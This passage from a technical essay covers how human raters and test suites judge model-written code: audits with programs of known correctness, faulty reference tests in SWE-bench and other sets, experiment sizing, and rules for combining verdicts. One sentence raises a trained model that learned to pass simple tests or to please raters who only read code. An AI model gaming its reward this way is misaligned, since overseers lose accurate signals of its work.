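Only one of the four raters caught the fault, although counting correct verdicts would give two. The third rater gave the right verdict because they misread the request, and would probably reject a correct program for the same reason.

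The team can also reuse saved tests. Running them on a trusted solution will reveal many wrong expected outputs. Running them on other programs for the same request may reveal a fault that another rater missed. If one rater's test fails on a program that another rater approved, a third person should review the disagreement.

Zhuo and colleagues also saved inputs, execution results and users' actions, though they found these records noisy. They encouraged written reasons but didn't require them, which is understandable for a public website. A team that pays its raters can require them.

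### Second raters and audits

McAleese and colleagues had a more experienced person review a random selection of tasks, covering 14% of the median contractor's work. A team should do the same and also send every disagreement and every "unsure" to another rater. Reviewing only disagreements would miss mistakes that raters share.

The second rater should reach a verdict before seeing the first rater's. Afterwards, the saved tests can help settle any disagreement. Contractors in the study by McAleese and colleagues agreed more often about which of two code reviews was better when they had a description of a known bug. They also tended to score their own reviews higher than independent raters did, which is a good reason not to ask raters to recheck their own work.

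To measure raters' error rates, the team can mix programs of known correctness into the ordinary work without telling raters which ones they are. Wong and Tan (2025), in *Aligning Crowd-sourced Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning on Code Generation*, used 19 such questions to estimate the reliability of ten students, who labelled individual lines of code as right or wrong. Nineteen is a small number for verdicts on whole programs. If a rater approves 40% of incorrect programs, an audit with 20 incorrect programs estimates that rate to within about 21 percentage points. Estimating it to within ten points takes about 92 incorrect programs. An audit can therefore measure a whole team fairly well, but for one person it will mostly reveal serious problems.

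Inserted bugs are convenient for audits because the team knows what is wrong with each program. But McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their inserted bugs differed considerably from the mistakes models naturally make, so an audit should also include unaltered programs from the model raters are currently judging.

### Errors in the reference suite

A team usually decides whether an audit program is correct by running a reference suite. That suite may be too weak to catch wrong programs, or it may have faults that make it reject correct ones. OpenAI found many such faults in 2026 when it audited two benchmarks built from real changes to shared software projects (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026; *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*).

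| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks that people reviewed | 138 that the o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts | 286 that an automatic filter had flagged |
| Engineers per task | at least six | five |
| Tasks found to be flawed | 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 | 249 according to the engineers, 200 according to a review by AI agents and a researcher |
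| Share of the whole set | at least 16% | 34.1% or 27.4% |

The 59.4% is a share of only the audited problems in SWE-bench Verified, which exclude the other 362. In SWE-bench Pro, the 445 unflagged tasks were not sent to the engineers.

One test in SWE-bench Verified imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the request. A correct program that uses a different name fails immediately. Other tests check three fixes when the request describes only one. Three experts independently reviewed every problem for such defects before OpenAI released the set in 2024, so reading the tests carefully evidently doesn't catch them all.

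Looking at problems that models fail is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but it rarely finds tests that are too weak. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) instead examined changes that had passed. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), 68 of the 877 changes in that study failed once the researchers ran all of the developers' available tests. A tool that searches for inputs on which a change and the reference solution behave differently flagged 260 changes, including 215 that the developers' tests had not caught.

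The researchers examined 77 of the flagged changes by hand, judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and remained uncertain about the other 51. A difference from the reference solution is a good reason to investigate, but the request may allow both behaviours. The same review describes an audit in which fixing the software that reads test logs, without editing any test, changed the recorded result for 79 changes on SWE-bench Verified.

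Collections of programming exercises have similar problems. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) examined one accepted program for each of 50 APPS problems that its model had apparently solved, and found that 60% of these programs were wrong. The model was small and had 10,000 attempts at each problem, which gave it many chances to pass by luck. The share of wrong programs is probably lower when the model has only one attempt.

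The AlphaCode researchers reduced the corresponding figure from 62% to 4% on their own collection, CodeContests. They dropped problems with too few tests and created new inputs by altering existing ones, keeping only those for which 30 correct programs gave the same output. Even so, *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that the finished suite rejected some correct programs. Some altered inputs broke the rules in the request, such as a zero where it specified a positive number. Other tests accepted only one output when several were valid.

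Adding tests cannot let more wrong programs through, but it can cause more correct ones to fail. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) found that added tests lowered the average share of wrong programs that passed from 8.27% to 2.11%. On 134 of the 257 problems that received new tests, they also lowered the pass rate of programs known to be correct.

These errors distort the measured performance of raters. Suppose raters approve 40% of wrong programs and reject 10% of correct ones, and the audit includes 100 of each. The suite passes ten of the wrong programs and rejects ten of the correct ones. Among the 100 programs that the suite labels incorrect, raters approve 36 of the 90 wrong ones and 9 of the 10 correct ones. Their false positive rate therefore appears to be 45%, and their false rejection rate 15%. Both figures are too high because some of the raters' correct verdicts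 count as mistakes.

In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, weak APPS tests could therefore have inflated the false rejection rate but not the false positive rate. They counted a program as incorrect only if it failed a test, so the false positive rate would be too high only if some tests were faulty.

### Preparing programs for an audit

Before relying on a test suite, a team should run it on several correct and several incorrect programs for each request. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) judges test suites this way, using a pool of each. The correct programs should use different approaches. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) points out that a single correct solution may return an output even for an invalid input, so it can't reliably confirm that a test is valid.

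The incorrect programs should be hard to catch. *SWE-ABS* (2026) generates plausible wrong programs that pass the existing tests, then writes new tests to reject them. Programs for public competition exercises can also be checked on the competition's own judging site. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports that the official site rejected four of 216 programs that had passed an inherited test suite.

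Tests should check what a program achieves and leave the method open. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this to security. Its test for unauthorised access, for instance, accepts a program whether it refuses the visitor or redirects them. On tasks that already had human-written security tests, tests designed this way reduced the rate of wrongly rejected secure programs by 83%.

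Someone should then check the expected outputs by hand, though they may not need to check every test. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* represents a suite as a table with one row per wrong program and one column per test, containing 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The table's rank is the largest number of independent columns, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If a suite of 200 tests has rank 12, then 12 well-chosen tests catch every program in the table that the full suite catches. A new program with a different fault could still pass those 12.

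If the tests and a specialist can't settle whether a program is correct, the team should leave it out of the audit. The remaining programs will be somewhat easier to judge than ordinary work, so the audit will probably slightly overstate how accurate raters are.

### The missing experiment

With programs of known correctness, a team could test directly whether running code helps. It would show the same programs to raters under three conditions:

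| Condition | What raters have |
|---|---|
| Reading only | The request and the code |
| Run button | The same, plus a prepared environment in which they can run the code on their own inputs |
| Supplied tests | The same as the Run-button condition, plus five tests with expected outputs |

Comparing the first two conditions measures the effect of running code, and comparing the last two measures what supplied tests add. A person or model should write those tests from the request alone. Tests from the reference suite would reveal the answer to raters, because the team uses that suite to decide which programs are correct.

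Each rater would work under all three conditions, in separate blocks and in random order, and would never see the same problem twice. The blocks are separate because people may read less carefully when they know they can run tests, and the team wants to measure that change as part of the effect. In the reading-only block, the team has to prevent raters from running the code elsewhere, preferably by supervising the session. The problems would be new so that raters can't look up published solutions.

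Raters would have up to ten minutes for half of the verdicts and up to thirty for the other half. If the Run button helps only with the longer limit, raters probably need the extra time to devise tests. Half of the programs would come from a model before feedback training and half from the same model afterwards. The result for the trained model would depend on whether its training had rewarded passing simple tests or pleasing people who only read the code.

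The main results would be the false positive rate, the false rejection rate and the minutes per verdict. The team should also report how often raters answered "unsure", and decide beforehand how to count those answers. Otherwise a condition could appear to reduce false positives only because it led raters to answer "unsure" more often.

### How many programs the experiment needs

Suppose that people who only read approve 48% of incorrect programs, about the rate that Wen and colleagues found after training, and that a Run button lowers this to 38%. The number of incorrect programs needed in each group is about

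*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two false positive rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Smaller differences need many more verdicts:

| Difference to detect | Programs per group | Rater-hours per group, at ten minutes each |
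|---|---|---|
| False positives fall from 48% to 38% | 380 incorrect | 63 |
| False positives fall from 48% to 43% | 1,550 incorrect | 258 |
| False rejections rise from 10% to 15% | 680 correct | 113 |

Wen and colleagues based each model's false positive rate on roughly 100 incorrect programs. With 100 per group, an experiment would detect a fall in that rate from 48% to 38% only about 30% of the time.

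The formula treats every verdict as independent, but some raters are more lenient than others. If separate groups of raters worked under each condition and each person judged *m* incorrect programs, the team would have to multiply *n* by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *ρ* is the correlation between verdicts by the same rater. With 20 programs per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95. Each group then needs about 740 verdicts from 37 raters, or 123 hours. Having every rater work under all the conditions reduces this penalty, because a lenient rater is lenient in each. It doesn't remove the penalty entirely, since a Run button may help some people more than others. Verdicts on the same program are also related, so the analysis has to allow for differences between programs as well.

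Even without this correction, the full design would take up to 760 rater-hours, with 380 incorrect programs per condition, split evenly between the two time limits, and the same number of correct ones. The whole study by Wen and colleagues, including the half about answering questions, took 150 rater-hours. A team with a smaller budget could drop the supplied tests and the longer time limit, and keep the comparison between reading programs and running them. Finding out whether the Run button helps less on the trained model's programs takes about four times as many verdicts as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

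### Combining verdicts with test results

When a team has both a rater's verdict and some automatic test results, it needs a rule for combining them. Suppose the rater approves 40% of wrong programs and rejects 10% of correct ones, while the tests pass 10% of wrong programs and reject 5% of correct ones. If their mistakes are independent, the possible rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
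|---|---|---|
| Follow the rater | 40% | 10% |
| Follow the tests | 10% | 5% |
| Accept only if both approve | 4% | 14.5% |
| Accept if either approves | 46% | 0.5% |
| Investigate whenever they disagree | 4% | 0.5% |

The last rule looks best, assuming the investigation always finds the right answer. If half the programs are wrong, the rule also requires someone to investigate 28% of all the programs. If the rater tries the same simple inputs as the automatic tests, up to 10% of wrong programs could pass both checks.

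A team can also pool verdicts from several raters and give more weight to the reliable ones. Wong and Tan do this for each line of code. If rater *i* labels lines correctly with probability *p*ᵢ, and a line is equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, then

log-odds that the line is right = Σ *e*ᵢ × log(*p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ)),

where *e*ᵢ is 1 if the rater calls the line right and −1 if the rater calls it wrong. Suppose two raters with 60% reliability call a line right and one with 90% reliability calls it wrong. A majority vote would accept the line, but the formula gives it only a 20% chance of being right.

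This method assigns each rater a single reliability figure, though raters may be much better at recognising correct code than at catching faults. For verdicts on whole programs, a team can instead use the two error rates from its audit. With the rater above, an approval multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, while a rejection divides them by 0.6/0.1, or 6, so one rejection outweighs two approvals.

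Wong and Tan reward a program according to the share of its lines that the pooled labels mark as right. Their own example, shown here with different names, illustrates why this is risky. The function should return the highest common factor of two numbers:

```python
def common_factor(x, y):
    while y != 0:
        saved = x
        y = x % y
        x = y
    return x
```

The first line in the loop should be `saved = y` and the last should be `x = saved`. Four of the six lines are right, so the program would score 67%, although it returns 0 whenever `y` is not 0. Labels on individual lines are more useful for showing a second rater where to look than for scoring the program.

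Training on these scores raised the share of exercises solved at the first attempt by an average of only 0.2 percentage points across 17 models on each of two standard benchmarks. The feedback covered only 15 problems per model, and the experiment didn't compare pooled line labels with ordinary verdicts, so it can't show which trains a model better.

### More labels or deeper checks

A team can buy three ten-minute verdicts or one thirty-minute verdict for the same cost. The better choice depends on whether raters make the same mistakes. Suppose each rater approves 40% of incorrect programs. Two raters will both approve 16% of those programs if their mistakes are independent, but 40% if they miss the same faults. A team can measure how often raters make the same mistakes by having two people judge each incorrect program in an audit.

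Even if three raters make mistakes independently, a majority vote lowers the false positive rate only from 40% to 35%. Requiring all three to approve lowers it to 6%, but then 27% of correct programs receive at least one rejection. It makes more sense to treat a single rejection as a reason to recheck the program, starting with the test that failed.

If raters mostly miss the same faults, extra verdicts of the same type mainly add confidence in the wrong answer. The team should then spend the money on longer sessions, unusual inputs or a specialist who reads the code. For training data, the team could also collect single verdicts on more programs, which works best when raters tend to make different mistakes. The experiment above would help the team choose by letting it compare thirty-minute verdicts with majority votes among three ten-minute ones.
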